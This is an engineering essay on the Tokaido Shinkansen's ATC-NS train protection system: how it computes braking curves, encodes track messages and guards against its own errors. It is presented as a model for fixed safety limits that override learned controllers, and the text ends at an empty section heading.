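# Automatic train protection as a model for fixed safety limits on learned controllers: the case of ATC-NS

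## What train protection does, and what a learned controller is

ATC-NS is the digital automatic train control system of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed railway between Tokyo and Osaka. Since 2006 it has calculated each train's speed limit at each point of the line, and it brakes any train that exceeds that limit, whatever the driver does. Railway engineers call this function train protection. The *Train Protection Strategy* (2025) of RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, defines it as "a train control function that is independent of the train driving function", which applies the brakes to stop a train going too far or too fast.

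That independence makes the system interesting outside railways. Engineers now use programs that learned their behaviour from data to control cars, aircraft, robots and office software, and nobody can fully predict what such a program will do. One response is to leave the program as it is and add a separate mechanism, fixed and not learned, that checks the program's actions or their effects and overrides them before they do harm. Such a mechanism is a protection layer. The controller is whatever proposes the next action, whether a human driver, a conventional program or a trained model.

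### Why the signal moved into the cab

The friction between steel wheels and steel rails is about an eighth of what road vehicles have (Pachl, 2021, *Railway Signalling Principles*), so a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Railways therefore do not rely on the driver's eyesight to stop trains running at speed. A signal shows whether the next stretch of line is clear, and an indication a full braking distance before it warns the driver if it is at stop.

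This works only if the driver sees and reads every signal. At 200 km/h a train covers about 56 metres a second, so the driver has about five and a half seconds to read a signal that comes into view 300 metres ahead. At 250 km/h the driver has a little over four. *Signal sighting times at 160, 200 and 250 km/hr* (Colbeck, Fletcher and Bunting, 1972) reports sighting times that British Rail researchers sampled on selected routes, after a colleague suggested finding the highest safe speed for lineside signals before trains went up to 200 km/h. German regulations require lines with speeds above 160 km/h to have equipment that can guide a train as well as stop it, according to the rail journal Deine Bahn (2021). Yoshiyuki Onda of JR East, which runs the Shinkansen lines north of Tokyo, explains Japan's choice the same way in Highlighting Japan's *Safety First* (2017), saying that a driver at Shinkansen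 speed cannot check a lineside signal by eye.

Cab signalling displays the permission to proceed, usually as a speed, at the driver's desk, so fog no longer matters much. The data reach the train through the rails, a cable along the track or radio. If the line ahead becomes blocked after the train has passed the last signal, a continuous system can also warn the driver at once.

A display alone does not restrain the driver, and some older cab signals only helped the driver watch the signals outside. The German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO counts a train as guided by its display only if the same equipment can also stop the train and continuously supervises its speed.

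### Warning, stopping and supervising

The weakest form of protection is a warning. Japan's railways first tried cab alarms that could not apply the brakes, and drivers still ran past signals. According to Nippon Foundation's *Transition of Automatic Train Protection Devices*, the railways adopted automatic train stop (ATS) across the country in 1966, after a collision at Mikawashima station in 1962. In the version for general lines, an alarm sounded in the cab, and if the driver did not confirm it within five seconds, the emergency brake came on regardless of the train's speed. A driver who confirmed the alarm was back in control of the train. Coenraad (2023), in *An Introduction to Intermittent and Continuous ATP*, notes that with most early systems an acknowledgement let the driver release the brakes and even accelerate.

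The button therefore protects against a driver who has collapsed or is not paying attention at all, but much less well against one who presses it out of habit. A British case shows how little a warning can achieve. At Fletton Junction, a train went through a 40 km/h speed restriction too fast and lurched, slightly injuring four people. The driver had probably forgotten the restriction because of distraction and tiredness caused by family troubles. *Summary of Learning 11. Overspeeding* (2026) adds that no engineering control prevented the overspeeding.

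An automatic stop brakes the train whether or not the driver has acknowledged a warning. The simplest form acts once the train has passed a signal at danger, so the railway must keep enough empty track beyond the signal for the fastest train with the worst permitted brakes to stop. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) also checks speed, but it acts only at signals at junctions, some speed restrictions and the ends of terminal tracks. RSSB puts its coverage at about 40% of the main-line network.

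ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), from the British rail regulator, credits TPWS with removing about 85% of the main-line risk from signals passed at danger. RSSB's figure is 60%, for a broader risk that includes overspeeding and buffer-stop collisions. But drivers passed 288 signals at danger in the financial year 2023/24, and RSSB classes 71 of these as potentially significant or severe. ORR also describes a habit called "reset and go", in which a driver stopped by TPWS resets the equipment and carries on without the signaller's authority.

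Continuous speed supervision closes most of these gaps. The equipment constantly compares the train's speed with a braking curve, which gives the highest permitted speed at each distance from the point where the train must have stopped or slowed. It can intervene well before the signal, while the train still has room to brake. Some systems supervise speed continuously but receive new data only at fixed points. If the signal ahead clears, a train using such a system must keep to the old curve until it reaches the next data point. On a busy line this delay reduces capacity, which is one reason to send data continuously through the rails.

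### The ATC of 1964

The Tokaido Shinkansen had continuous supervision from its first day, 1 October 1964, when its top speed was 210 km/h. Okajima (岡嶋, 2023), in *東海道新幹線を支える技術の歩みとたゆまぬ進化への道筋*, an account by an executive of the line's operator, describes the original analogue system. Equipment on the ground sent a signal through the rails, and the signal's frequency indicated one of six speed steps: 210, 160, 110, 70, 30 or 0 km/h. The train picked up the signal, displayed the permitted speed in the cab and braked automatically if it was running faster. A train closing on the one ahead received a lower step in each successive section, and each time it braked hard to the new speed and then released the brakes, which passengers noticed. Most of the control logic was also on the ground, and each step was the same for every train, whatever its braking performance. Ito, Shibuya and colleagues (2003),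 in *The New Train Control System of Tokaido Shinkansen*, contrast this "multistep" braking with the continuous braking of the planned replacement, which moved the main part of the calculation on board.

### Driving, protecting and setting routes

Driving a train, protecting it and setting its route are separate jobs that are easy to confuse. Driving means choosing when to accelerate, coast and brake so that the train arrives on time and stops in the right place. Protecting means enforcing limits on the train's movement, however it is driven. Setting routes means deciding which track a train will take and moving the points, the movable rails at junctions, to match.

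The COMTRAC computer system has set routes and rearranged disrupted timetables on the Tokaido Shinkansen since 1972. Such systems can make bad decisions, and Pachl lists a malfunction of automatic route setting among the ordinary reasons for cancelling a route. A bad decision normally leaves a train waiting for the wrong platform rather than causing a collision, because a separate mechanism, the interlocking, clears a signal only after it has locked the points and excluded every conflicting movement. Train protection follows the same pattern, in which one system requests an action and another, with a much simpler decision to make, can block it.

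Driving and protection both involve braking, which makes them easier to confuse. ATC slows a Shinkansen train as it approaches a station, and the driver makes the fine adjustments that stop it at the mark, according to the Nippon.com article *Safety and Convenience*. In 2023 Okajima described plans to automate more of the driving. The driver would start the train by hand, and a machine would then control its speed and stop it. The machine would take over part of the driver's job but would not replace ATC.

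How much train protection must guarantee depends on how much the railway trusts whoever is driving. Coenraad explains that the reasoning behind simple train stops is that an accident requires the driver and the equipment to fail together, so their probabilities can be multiplied. To use invented figures, if a driver misses one red signal in 10,000 and the equipment fails to act one time in 1,000, both fail at one red signal in 10 million. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent and inspections find hidden equipment faults soon enough. The failures are no longer independent once the driver relies on a cab display, because a single wrong indication can both mislead the driver and disable the check.

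Railways have dealt with this in two ways. The French high-speed system makes the display trustworthy to the highest standard and is designed on the assumption that the driver will obey it, so it relies less on automatic braking. The Dutch and German systems that Coenraad describes allow for the possibility that the display may be wrong and the driver misled, so they rely entirely on speed supervision that can apply the emergency brake. Only the second approach suits a controller that nobody trusts, and railways already use it for automatic driving. Coenraad writes that automatic driving equipment is usually not built to the standard of safety equipment, so the supervision behind it has to be. Since 2018, trains on the central London section of the Thameslink route have run automatically under full protection of this kind.

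### Fail-safe

A protection layer can break. Engineers call a device fail-safe if its likely faults leave the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without harm. The standard example is the track circuit, a length of rail that forms part of an electrical circuit. A source feeds current into the rails at one end, and a detector at the other end shows the section as clear as long as current arrives. A train's axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, so the detector loses its current and shows the section as occupied. A broken wire or a dead power supply also cuts off the current, so the signal at the entrance to the section goes to stop and trains wait.

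A fail-safe system can still fail dangerously. If heavy rust keeps the axles from making contact with the rails, the current still arrives and the section reads clear with a train standing on it. British engineers call this a wrong-side failure. Many railways guard against it with an operating rule, typically that at least one train a day must run over each section to keep the rails clean.

Train protection relies on the fact that stopping is generally the safest thing for a train to do when something goes wrong. Hirao (2013), in *Safety Technologies on Railway Signalling and Functional Safety*, calls this a specific feature of railway signalling. An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping.

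### Learned controllers

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules someone wrote by hand. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well on examples or in a simulator. With present methods, nobody can get a full account of the controller's behaviour by examining these numbers.

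Testing cannot make up for this, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all and nobody knows which ones a neural network treats alike. The number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. A conventional program can have as many inputs, but its rules sort them into groups. The rule "if the speed exceeds the limit, brake" treats every excessive speed alike, so a few tests and a reading of the code cover them all. With a neural network, even two images that look identical to a person can produce different outputs.

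The other reason is statistical. If a controller runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is equivalent to 1,000 vehicles running day and night for 34 years. The result also no longer holds if the developer retrains the controller or the conditions of use change.

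Human drivers are no more transparent than learned controllers. Nobody can list what a driver will do when tired or worried, and railways long ago stopped trying to predict it. The braking calculation in a system like ATC-NS models only the train and the track, not the driver, so in principle it would give the same result with a neural network at the controls. This raises the question of whether a fixed layer can limit a controller nobody fully understands, as it does a human driver.

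The railway case gives reason for hope, but it also shows that a protection layer designed without knowledge of the controller requires a good deal of knowledge about everything else. ORR points out that if someone enters too high a figure for a train's braking capability, automatic protection can no longer supervise its speed and stopping points safely. Someone must also have stated exactly what the layer is to prevent. That list is short for a train, but it may not exist for an open-ended task, one whose possible actions and harms nobody can list in advance.

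Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has different uses. Design documents record what engineers meant a system to do and what they assumed, but not how often those assumptions fail. A mathematical proof can cover every possible controller, including ones nobody has built yet, which testing cannot do. But the proof is about a model, so a train can still overrun if its real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones.

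Experiments test real learned controllers with real limits in place, but mostly in simulation and over hours rather than decades. Operating records cover decades, but they make it hard to tell what kept the trains safe. Okajima reports no passenger casualties from train accidents in the Tokaido Shinkansen's first 58 years, but he also notes that the line has no level crossings, no slow or freight trains and no public access, and the record doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Accident reports can trace a single failure to a wire or a line of code, but they don't show how common such failures are. Tests on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, come closest to the open-ended case but go out of date fastest. Standards show what regulators and engineers will accept, which is weaker than evidence that it works.

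## How ATC-NS sets and enforces a speed limit

Central Japan Railway, which runs the Tokaido Shinkansen, started using ATC-NS in March 2006. *The New ATC System of the Tokaido Shinkansen* (Ueno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) reports that the old system's ground equipment had come due for replacement in 2004. The company also changed how the system sets speed limits. The ground equipment used to send each train a speed, but now sends information from which the train works out its own limit.

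The company's engineers have outlined this principle in several conference papers. The fullest account of the design family is *デジタル ATC の開発と高信頼化に関する研究* (Watanabe [渡辺], 2014), a thesis by the engineer at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute who proposed it in the early 1990s. In it, Watanabe explains the method and reports tests of a prototype. He writes that railways with digital ATC differ in exactly what they transmit and how they draw the braking curve, but divide the work in the same way. Equipment on the ground detects trains and sends distance information through the rails as digital code, and equipment on the train uses it to calculate a single braking curve that allows for gradients and bends. The thesis's figures are for the prototype, so those for ATC-NS may differ.

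### Where the train ahead is

ATC-NS first uses track circuits to detect which sections of the line have trains on them. Equipment beside the line then uses this information and the route set by the interlocking to work out how many clear sections each train has ahead of it.

The ground equipment can therefore detect only which section a train is in. Watanabe's team tested the prototype on the Sanyo Shinkansen, which continues the Tokaido line west of Osaka, and the sections there were between 450 and 1,187 metres long. The train ahead could be anywhere in its section, so the system assumes it is at the end nearest the following train. The following train must be able to stop some metres before that end.

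This can waste most of a kilometre of free track, but the effect on the time between trains can be small. Watanabe simulated a commuter line with 200-metre trains and a top speed of 100 km/h, and compared digital ATC with an ideal system that uses the exact position of the rear of the train ahead. Near a station, digital ATC needed only about two seconds more between trains, provided the track circuits along the platform were short. A railway can therefore accept a coarse position on most of the line and install shorter track circuits only along platforms.

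### What the rails carry

In the prototype, each message from the ground to the train had 48 bits, 34 of them data. The data identified the track circuit and gave the number of clear sections ahead, the platform track the route led to, any temporary speed limit and the number of sections before that limit began. They also included one bit for ordering an emergency stop. The other 14 bits marked the start of the message and allowed the train to check it for errors. *Development of Digital ATC system* (Watanabe, Fukuda and colleagues, 1999) also lists the track circuit's number and the number of clear sections first among the information the ground transmits.

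Apart from the temporary limit, this message contains no speeds or distances in metres. The train looks up the length of each clear section in a stored database and adds the lengths together. A short message can therefore describe many kilometres of line, but only if the train's database is correct.

Short messages matter because the rails that carry them also carry the return current from the trains' motors, which is full of electrical noise at multiples of the 60 Hz supply frequency. Designers allow for 20 amperes of noise at each odd multiple but only one at each even multiple. The prototype's signal was centred on 480 Hz, the eighth multiple, and was narrow enough to fit between the seventh and the ninth. This limited it to 84 bits a second, so one message took about 0.6 seconds, during which a train at 230 km/h covers nearly 40 metres.

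Some messages do not arrive. In about 40 runs through the Sanyo test section, the longest interruption lasted 1.9 seconds. Watanabe considers gaps of up to about ten seconds safe in normal running, because the train still has the last braking curve it calculated. The train ahead normally only moves away, so an old message understates how much track is free. An emergency stop is the exception, because the line ahead has become less safe than the last message indicated. Watanabe therefore calls for a separate signal for emergency stops that the train can detect at once.

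This large advantage comes from the railway rather than the electronics. On a road, the car ahead may brake or another may cut in, so old information can overstate the clear distance ahead.

### Where the train itself is

The message from the ground identifies the section the train is in. The train works out its position within that section by counting the turns of its wheels, so that it can brake at the right point. Ueno and colleagues write that the new on-board equipment depends on accurate position detection.

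Counting wheel turns gives the correct distance travelled only if the stored wheel diameter is accurate. Wheels wear, and workshops regrind or replace them, after which someone has to enter the new diameter. If the real wheel is 1% larger than the stored figure, the train travels ten metres further in each kilometre than it counts, and the obstacle is nearer than the equipment calculates. If the wheel is smaller, the error only makes the train brake too early.

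Sliding is harder to deal with. A wheel that slides under braking turns too slowly, so the count falls short when accuracy matters most. The remedies Watanabe lists include counting the turns of an axle that has no motor, braking that axle more gently than the others, and comparing several axles. If the measured speed changes faster than a train can accelerate or brake, the equipment treats this as slipping or sliding and corrects the position in the safe direction.

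Errors still build up with distance, so the train needs fixed points at which to correct them. Most systems use transponders, small devices between the rails that transmit their location to a passing train. Watanabe's team tried using the boundaries between track circuits instead. Neighbouring circuits use different frequencies, so a change of frequency shows that the train has crossed a boundary. The train measures how far it travels past the boundary while it decodes the new section's number. It then looks up the boundary's location and adds that distance. The team checked this by stopping the test train about every 500 metres and comparing its calculated position with a measured one. The error never exceeded one metre in one direction or eight metres in the other.

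When a train has just been switched on, the system can identify which section the train is in but not its position within that section. The prototype allowed such a train to move only slowly until it had passed a fixed point. Suzuki (鈴木) of JR East writes in *デジタルATCの開発と導入* that the company's version for the Shinkansen lines north of Tokyo adds the expected measuring error to the safety margin, and applies the emergency brake at once if the train's position is lost altogether.

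### From distance to speed

With the distance known, the speed limit follows from school physics. Suppose the train is running at speed *v* and the near end of the occupied section is *d* metres ahead. The brakes take *τ* seconds to act, and in that time the train covers *vτ* metres without slowing. At a constant deceleration *b*, it then needs another *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. If it is to stop at least *m* metres short, its speed must satisfy

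*vτ* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d* − *m*

The highest speed that does so is

*v* = −*bτ* + √(*b*²*τ*² + 2*b*(*d* − *m*))

This example uses a deceleration of 2 km/h per second (0.556 m/s²), a delay of two seconds and a margin of 50 metres. These are round values, not those of ATC-NS.

| Distance to the occupied section | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 263 km/h |
| 3,000 m | 202 km/h |
| 2,000 m | 164 km/h |
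| 1,000 m | 113 km/h |
| 500 m | 77 km/h |
| 100 m | 23 km/h |
| 50 m | 0 km/h |

These speeds, plotted against distance, form the braking curve. The formula uses no information about the driver, and if its values are correct, one can prove that a train that brakes when it reaches the curve will stop in time.

The formula tolerates much less error in the values themselves. Suppose a train is running at 202 km/h with 3,000 metres to go, exactly on the curve, and its brakes are 10% weaker than the stored figure. It will need about 3,265 metres to stop, which takes it 265 metres into the occupied section. The 50-metre margin covers a braking shortfall of less than 2%. One extra second of delay adds 56 metres to the stopping distance, which is more than the whole margin.

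Most of the safety margin therefore has to come from *b*. Braking performance varies with friction, wheel diameter, cylinder pressure and mechanical losses, as Watanabe points out, so the equipment calculates with a lower deceleration than the specified one and uses different values for different speed ranges. The system also keeps comparing the train's speed with the curve and brakes harder if the train is above it, but this can compensate for weak brakes only until they are fully applied.

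Delay also matters in an earthquake. The railway's next trains are due to start braking 0.2 seconds after an earthquake is detected, down from about two seconds, the railway magazine Tetsudo Fan (鉄道ファン, 2026) reports in *JR東海，東海道・山陽新幹線の次期車両「S0系」を2029年7月に投入へ*. At 285 km/h, the speed of the current trains, a train would travel about 140 metres less before it starts to brake.

### Several curves, one limit

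A train ahead is only one reason to slow down. Bends and points have limits of their own, as do stretches where people are working. The formula needs one small change for these, because the train has to slow to some speed *u* and not to zero:

*vτ* + (*v*² − *u*²)/2*b* ≤ *d* − *m*

The on-board equipment draws a curve for every restriction between the train and its stopping point, and the lowest curve at the train's present position sets the limit. With the same illustrative values, suppose a train must stop in 4,000 metres and cross a set of points at 70 km/h in 2,000 metres. The stopping curve allows 235 km/h, but the curve for the points allows 178 km/h, so the limit is 178 km/h. Once the train is past the points, the stopping curve sets the limit. Adding a restriction can lower the limit but never raise it, so engineers can add new restrictions without rechecking the old ones.

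ATC-NS stores the train's length and keeps a speed limit in force until the rear of the train has cleared the restriction. If a long train accelerated as soon as its front left a bend, its last carriages would go round too fast.

The prototype's database held the start and end of each track circuit, bend and set of points. It also held the breaks between power supply areas, and the prototype drew curves that kept trains from stopping at them. A second set of data described the train's length, wheel size, and braking delay and deceleration. The prototype needed both sets because the safe speed at one spot depends on which train is there. Okajima recounts that trains on the Tokaido line used to slow to 250 km/h for bends of 2,500 metres' radius. Newer trains can tilt by up to one degree and take the same bends faster.

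Gradients change how quickly a train slows under braking. The steepest gradient on the line is 10 metres in a kilometre, and on the way down it, gravity reduces the train's deceleration by almost 0.1 m/s². If the whole 3,000 metres in the example sloped downhill this steeply, the permitted speed would fall from 202 to about 184 km/h.

Shinkansen trains take so long to stop that the prototype calculated its braking curves about ten kilometres ahead. To reduce computation, it spaced the points one metre apart close to the train, ten metres apart further out and a hundred metres apart beyond one kilometre. This required about 415 points instead of the 10,000 needed at one-metre spacing. The prototype joined the points with straight lines. Because a braking curve bulges upwards, these lines always lie below it, so the approximation makes the speed limit slightly too low but never too high.

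On the Tokaido line, the train uses its distance to the train ahead to calculate, on the move, where it must start braking. For JR East's digital ATC, engineers instead prepare braking curves in advance for each possible stopping section and store them on the train, which looks up the one it needs. Ito, Kubota and colleagues (2000), in *New Train Control System Of Tokaido Shinkansen*, contrast their approach with a stored-curve system of this kind, which others were developing for busy commuter lines.

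Engineers can check a stored set of curves one by one before any train uses them, whereas a program that computes curves has to be right for every combination of distance, gradient and restriction it may meet. But every change to the track or the brakes makes part of the stored set obsolete. Other countries do the calculation elsewhere. In the German LZB system, as Watanabe describes it, trains report their position, speed and braking ability through a cable between the rails, and a control centre calculates the braking points for all of them. The French TVM 430 sends permitted speeds for the beginning and end of each section, and the train draws a continuous curve from those. All of these designs can make the limit equally independent of the driver.

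### Braking once

When the train exceeds the speed the curve allows, the equipment applies the brakes. The 1964 system instead reduced speed in steps, each with its own delay and margin, and the railway had to set the steps for the train with the worst brakes. A train with better brakes reached the lower speed early, then ran slowly to the next section, where the brakes came on again without warning.

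A single braking curve removes these losses. Watanabe compares stepped and single braking for a Shinkansen train stopping from 230 km/h. The figure for stepped braking comes from a simulation, and the figures for single braking are calculated from curves for the three strongest of the train's seven brake settings.

| Method | Distance to stop | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped | 5,370 m | 2 min 53 s |
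| Single, setting 5 | 4,052 m | 2 min 8 s |
| Single, setting 6 | 3,656 m | 1 min 55 s |
| Single, setting 7 | 3,358 m | 1 min 45 s |

For each stop, the train can run at full speed for another 1,318 to 2,012 metres with as much protection as before. Here the better protection system is also the faster one, because it uses more exact data about the individual train instead of rough assumptions about all trains. The system also has the point where braking will start in advance, so it can apply the brakes gently at first.

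Following a curve is harder than braking to a fixed speed, since real brakes never match the calculation exactly. The prototype corrected for this with feedback, comparing the train's speed with the curve once a second. It chose a stronger brake setting the further the speed was above the curve and a weaker one the further it was below. ATC-NS also has a unit that selects the best brake setting, as Ito and colleagues explained in 2003, and a separate, simpler unit for emergency braking.

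Watanabe's team tried the feedback method in 12 runs between Kokura and Hakata on the Sanyo Shinkansen. They set the target 50 metres before the section boundary and varied the braking strength, the fineness of the control and the use of the electric brake. In all 12 runs the train followed the curve down to a standstill without releasing the brakes. Its average deviation from the curve ranged from 1.29 to 4.64 km/h.

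The team at first changed the brake setting for every 2 km/h of deviation. Changing it for every 1 km/h instead cut the average deviation from 4.6 to 1.36 km/h in otherwise similar runs. Using the electric brake raised the average deviation from 1.29 to 2.28 km/h, probably because the test train's old-fashioned electric brake was slow to change settings. Below 30 km/h the system held the brake setting constant to avoid repeated braking and releasing, so the train slowed more sharply at the end and stopped 25 to 30 metres before the target. The brakes often worked about three settings below the one the team had drawn the curve for, which suggests that the calculation was cautious and left plenty of braking force in reserve.

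The team also simulated a failure in which the ordinary brakes did not slow the train enough. When the speed reached a second, higher curve, the emergency brake came on, and the train still stopped before the target.

These results are good evidence that the control method works, but much weaker evidence about the margin, because the team tested only one type of train, empty and on dry rails. A dozen good stops cannot show how often a full train on wet rails would brake worse than the stored figure, and the formula is most sensitive to that figure.

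### What the driver still does

The curve is only an upper limit. The driver decides how fast to run beneath it, which takes skill on a line where the timetable fixes departures, arrivals and passing times in units of 15 seconds. Takami and Suzuki (髙見, 鈴木) of Central Japan Railway, in *東海道新幹線の自動運転システムに関する技術開発*, describe how drivers take account of signals, gradients, tunnels, planned slow sections and passenger comfort. If bad weather or a safety check forces the train to slow down unexpectedly, the driver recalculates the speeds to get back on time. ATC does none of this, and would not intervene even if a driver ran at half the permitted speed all day.

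ATC and the driver share the braking at stations, and much of ATC's braking there is routine, so the number of times it acts is a poor measure of how well people drive. Judging a controller by how often a protection layer overrides it requires separating such planned braking from the correction of mistakes.

To stop at the mark, the driver has to take back control of the brakes from ATC. In Takami and Suzuki's description of arrivals at Tokyo, the driver presses a confirmation once the train is below 30 km/h, and the ATC brake releases. This resembles the confirmation button of the 1966 train stop, except that the train is already moving slowly. At 30 km/h it has about 1% of the kinetic energy it has at 285 km/h, and with the illustrative values above it can stop in about 80 metres. A collision at 30 km/h could still hurt people.

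The railway leaves the last few metres of braking to the driver for the sake of precision. When it changed the timetable to allow 12 of its fastest trains an hour in each direction, it moved the start of ATC braking at Tokyo closer to the stopping point. This saves time but leaves less room for a driver who brakes too gently. The trains therefore have an assist brake, which is armed by a transponder before the station. If the driver releases the ATC brake and then does not brake hard enough, the assist brake stops the train from running too far.

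Central Japan Railway is now automating more of the driver's work. In September 2025, it announced that automatic braking to the platform mark would start at all Tokaido Shinkansen stations in autumn 2026. The automatic driving system that Okajima described is to follow, and Tetsudo Fan reports that the company's next trains, due in July 2029, will have it. The system checks every 0.1 seconds whether the train will be on time and plans a new speed profile if it will not. In a test in May 2023, it brought a train into Shizuoka two seconds early and nine millimetres short of the mark.

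The automatic system plans its speeds to stay within the limits ahead, so it should seldom need correcting. A controller that plans around its limits gives a much smoother ride than one that keeps running into them. The company developed the automatic system from the constant-speed function already in service, which, as Takami and Suzuki explain, takes its signal and track data from the ATC equipment. One wrong limit could therefore make the system drive at the wrong speed and also keep ATC from correcting it. The same could happen with a driver who relies on the cab display, though a driver who knows the line might at least be surprised by the limit.

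## How the equipment guards against its own errors

ATC-NS enforces a speed limit that depends on electronics, coded messages, stored data and software, and an error in any of them can make the limit wrong. The train brakes unnecessarily if the limit is too low. If it is too high, the override will not come when it is needed, and the people on board may not notice the error until then. Engineers cannot remove every error, so they try to design the equipment to make most errors cause unnecessary braking.

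### Two units with different jobs

Ito and colleagues describe an operation control unit, which chooses the brake step, and a simpler security control unit for emergency braking. The two units run different programs. The designers also duplicated all the devices on the train and on the ground.

The program that chooses the brake step is fairly complicated because it has to follow the curve closely and keep the ride smooth. The emergency program only has to decide whether the train is going too fast, so it is shorter, has fewer places for mistakes, and can be checked more thoroughly. If a mistake in the brake-step program leaves the brakes off, the emergency curve soon drops below the train's speed and the emergency program stops the train. In Watanabe's prototype, the train stored a separate delay, deceleration and stopping margin for the emergency brake, so a wrong figure for ordinary braking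 would not necessarily affect the emergency curve.

Because one unit orders brake steps and the other orders the emergency brake, their results do not need to be compared. Two different programs often calculate slightly different but acceptable speeds from the same data, and an exact comparison would treat every such difference as a fault. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a similar arrangement in Canadian CANDU nuclear reactors, where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms without any vote between them.

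Dividing the work helps much less if both units use the same wrong input. A wrong wheel diameter, for example, would misplace both curves.

### Comparing two processors

Electronic faults need another defence, since a failing chip can corrupt the output of a correct program. Watanabe's design uses two processors, A and B, which run in step. In every control cycle, a separate circuit compares all their outputs and self-test results. In these tests, the processors compare their program memories 32 bytes at a time, write test values into working memory and read them back, and check their clocks against another oscillator. Without the tests, a fault in a rarely used part of A could go unnoticed until B developed the same fault, and the comparison would then find no difference.

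A mismatch shows that one processor is wrong, but not which one. On a railway this hardly matters, because the system can withhold permission to proceed and stop the trains. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish signalling system around Gothenburg that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, if the two computers controlling the slats and flaps disagree, that system disconnects after a short delay. Disconnecting it is acceptable only because the crew has backup procedures for landing without it.

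Comparing two processors makes the equipment stop more often. If each processor makes an error once in 10,000 hours, the comparison turns nearly all of these errors into safe stops, but the pair stops about once in 5,000 hours because an error in either processor is enough. A third processor solves this, since the two that agree can carry on without the other. *Interlocking in the Cloud* (Steffens, 2025) describes a current Siemens platform that compares two copies of the software for safety and adds a third for availability. The platform uses ordinary commercial computers, and *The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (Steffens and Valvoda) shows interlockings running on it in data centres at different sites.

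Voting is slightly less safe than stopping at the first disagreement. Bishop calculates that if different programs each have a 90% chance of containing no faults, both programs in a pair are faulty in 1% of cases, but at least two out of three are faulty in about 3%. On Airbus aircraft, the flight controls have to keep working, so when one pair shuts itself down, another takes over.

The comparison does not cover every part. An amplifier sends the final signal to the rails, so Watanabe's design measures the amplifier's output. If, for instance, an oscillator has drifted to a frequency with a different meaning, this measurement detects the error and a standby transmitter takes over. The unpowered position of a relay contact means the restrictive condition. The equipment also briefly forces each input to zero to detect any contact that permanently indicates "clear".

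Comparing program memories byte by byte makes sense only if both processors hold the same program. A programming mistake or a wrong message from the ground therefore produces the same wrong output in both.

### A wrong message that looks right

A lost message is usually harmless because the train keeps its old braking curve, but it is dangerous if noise turns a message into a different valid one. For example, changing a single bit can turn the binary number for three clear sections into the number for seven.

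For practical use, Watanabe proposed a 66-bit message, somewhat longer than the one in his tests. Eight bits mark the start, 50 carry data and eight are check bits calculated from the data. Any two valid messages differ in at least four bits, so one, two or three wrong bits cannot turn one valid message into another. The train also acts on a message only after receiving the same data twice.

Watanabe estimated how often a false message would still get through. In the tests on the Sanyo Shinkansen, about 0.6% of the 48-bit messages contained an error, leaving aside those that the train inevitably lost at section boundaries. Dividing by 48 gives a bit error rate *p* of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, or one wrong bit in 8,000. There are 424,270 ways to choose four wrong bits from the 58 that follow the start marker, so the chance of an undetected error in one message is about

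424,270 × *p*⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁰

At 84 bits a second, the train receives about 4,580 messages an hour. The rate at which two in a row contain undetected errors is then

4,580 × (1.04 × 10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour

For one train, that is one false message in about two trillion years. The estimate is pessimistic in some respects. It counts every four-bit error as undetected, although the check bits would catch most of them, and it doesn't require the two false messages to be identical.

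But Watanabe's calculation also assumes that bit errors are independent, so that a wrong bit makes its neighbours no more likely to be wrong. Electrical noise often comes in bursts, which can corrupt many bits at once. In a bad case, every failed message in the tests would have consisted of random bits. About one in 256 random messages passes an eight-bit check, so the train would then miss about two errors in every 100,000 messages, over 200,000 times as many as Watanabe calculated.

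The second reception then provides most of the protection against random errors, since two random bursts will almost never produce the same 50 data bits. It offers much less protection against a fault that repeats. If the ground equipment composes a wrong message and adds the correct check bits, the message will arrive twice and pass every test on the train, so only the checks inside the ground equipment can stop it.

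The pattern of the noise matters more than its amount. In one series of tests, the receiving equipment sat directly above a motor, and 1.15% of messages failed. Using that rate in the formula multiplies the result by about 180, but it remains below one in 100 trillion hours.

Watanabe's team saw no false message get through in roughly 40 runs, but this does little to confirm the estimate. Confirming the per-message figure with 95% confidence would take about 29 billion messages without an undetected error, or about 700 years of listening.

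### The track database

The message gives the number of clear sections, and the train looks up their lengths in a database. If the database lists a 1,000-metre section as 1,100 metres long, the train will place the end of the clear track 100 metres too far ahead, which is twice the 50-metre margin in the earlier example. Both processors will calculate the same result from the wrong length, so comparing their results will not reveal the error. Safety therefore depends on the accuracy of the database as much as on the brakes.

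Watanabe lists four ways the track data can be unsafe. Someone may enter data that do not match the real track, the entries may contradict one another, a fault may corrupt them, or the software that handles them may contain a mistake.

His main remedy is to store the same fact in several forms. The entry for a track circuit lists its start, end, length and neighbouring circuits, although the start and end already determine the length. If someone enters the end of a section 100 metres too far along, the stored length no longer matches, and the next section appears to begin before this one has ended. Check codes on each block of data reveal later corruption. The entries also help the train to check messages, because a message should arrive on the frequency listed for its section.

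Watanabe proposes developing the software with formal methods, in which engineers write the specification in mathematical notation. This removes ambiguities and lets tools help turn the specification into code.

These measures deal well with contradictions, corruption and typing errors, but do much less about data that are consistent but wrong. If a surveyor records a boundary in the wrong place and someone calculates the section's length and the next section's start from that figure, all the entries will agree. The same happens if the railway moves a boundary without updating the database. During a change, trains on JR East's lines carry both the old and the new data, and the message from the ground indicates which version to use. This prevents mix-ups between versions, but someone still has to measure the track correctly. A train could also check the stored section length by counting its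 wheel turns between boundaries, though a mismatch might instead mean that the stored wheel diameter is wrong.

### The Elektra safety bag

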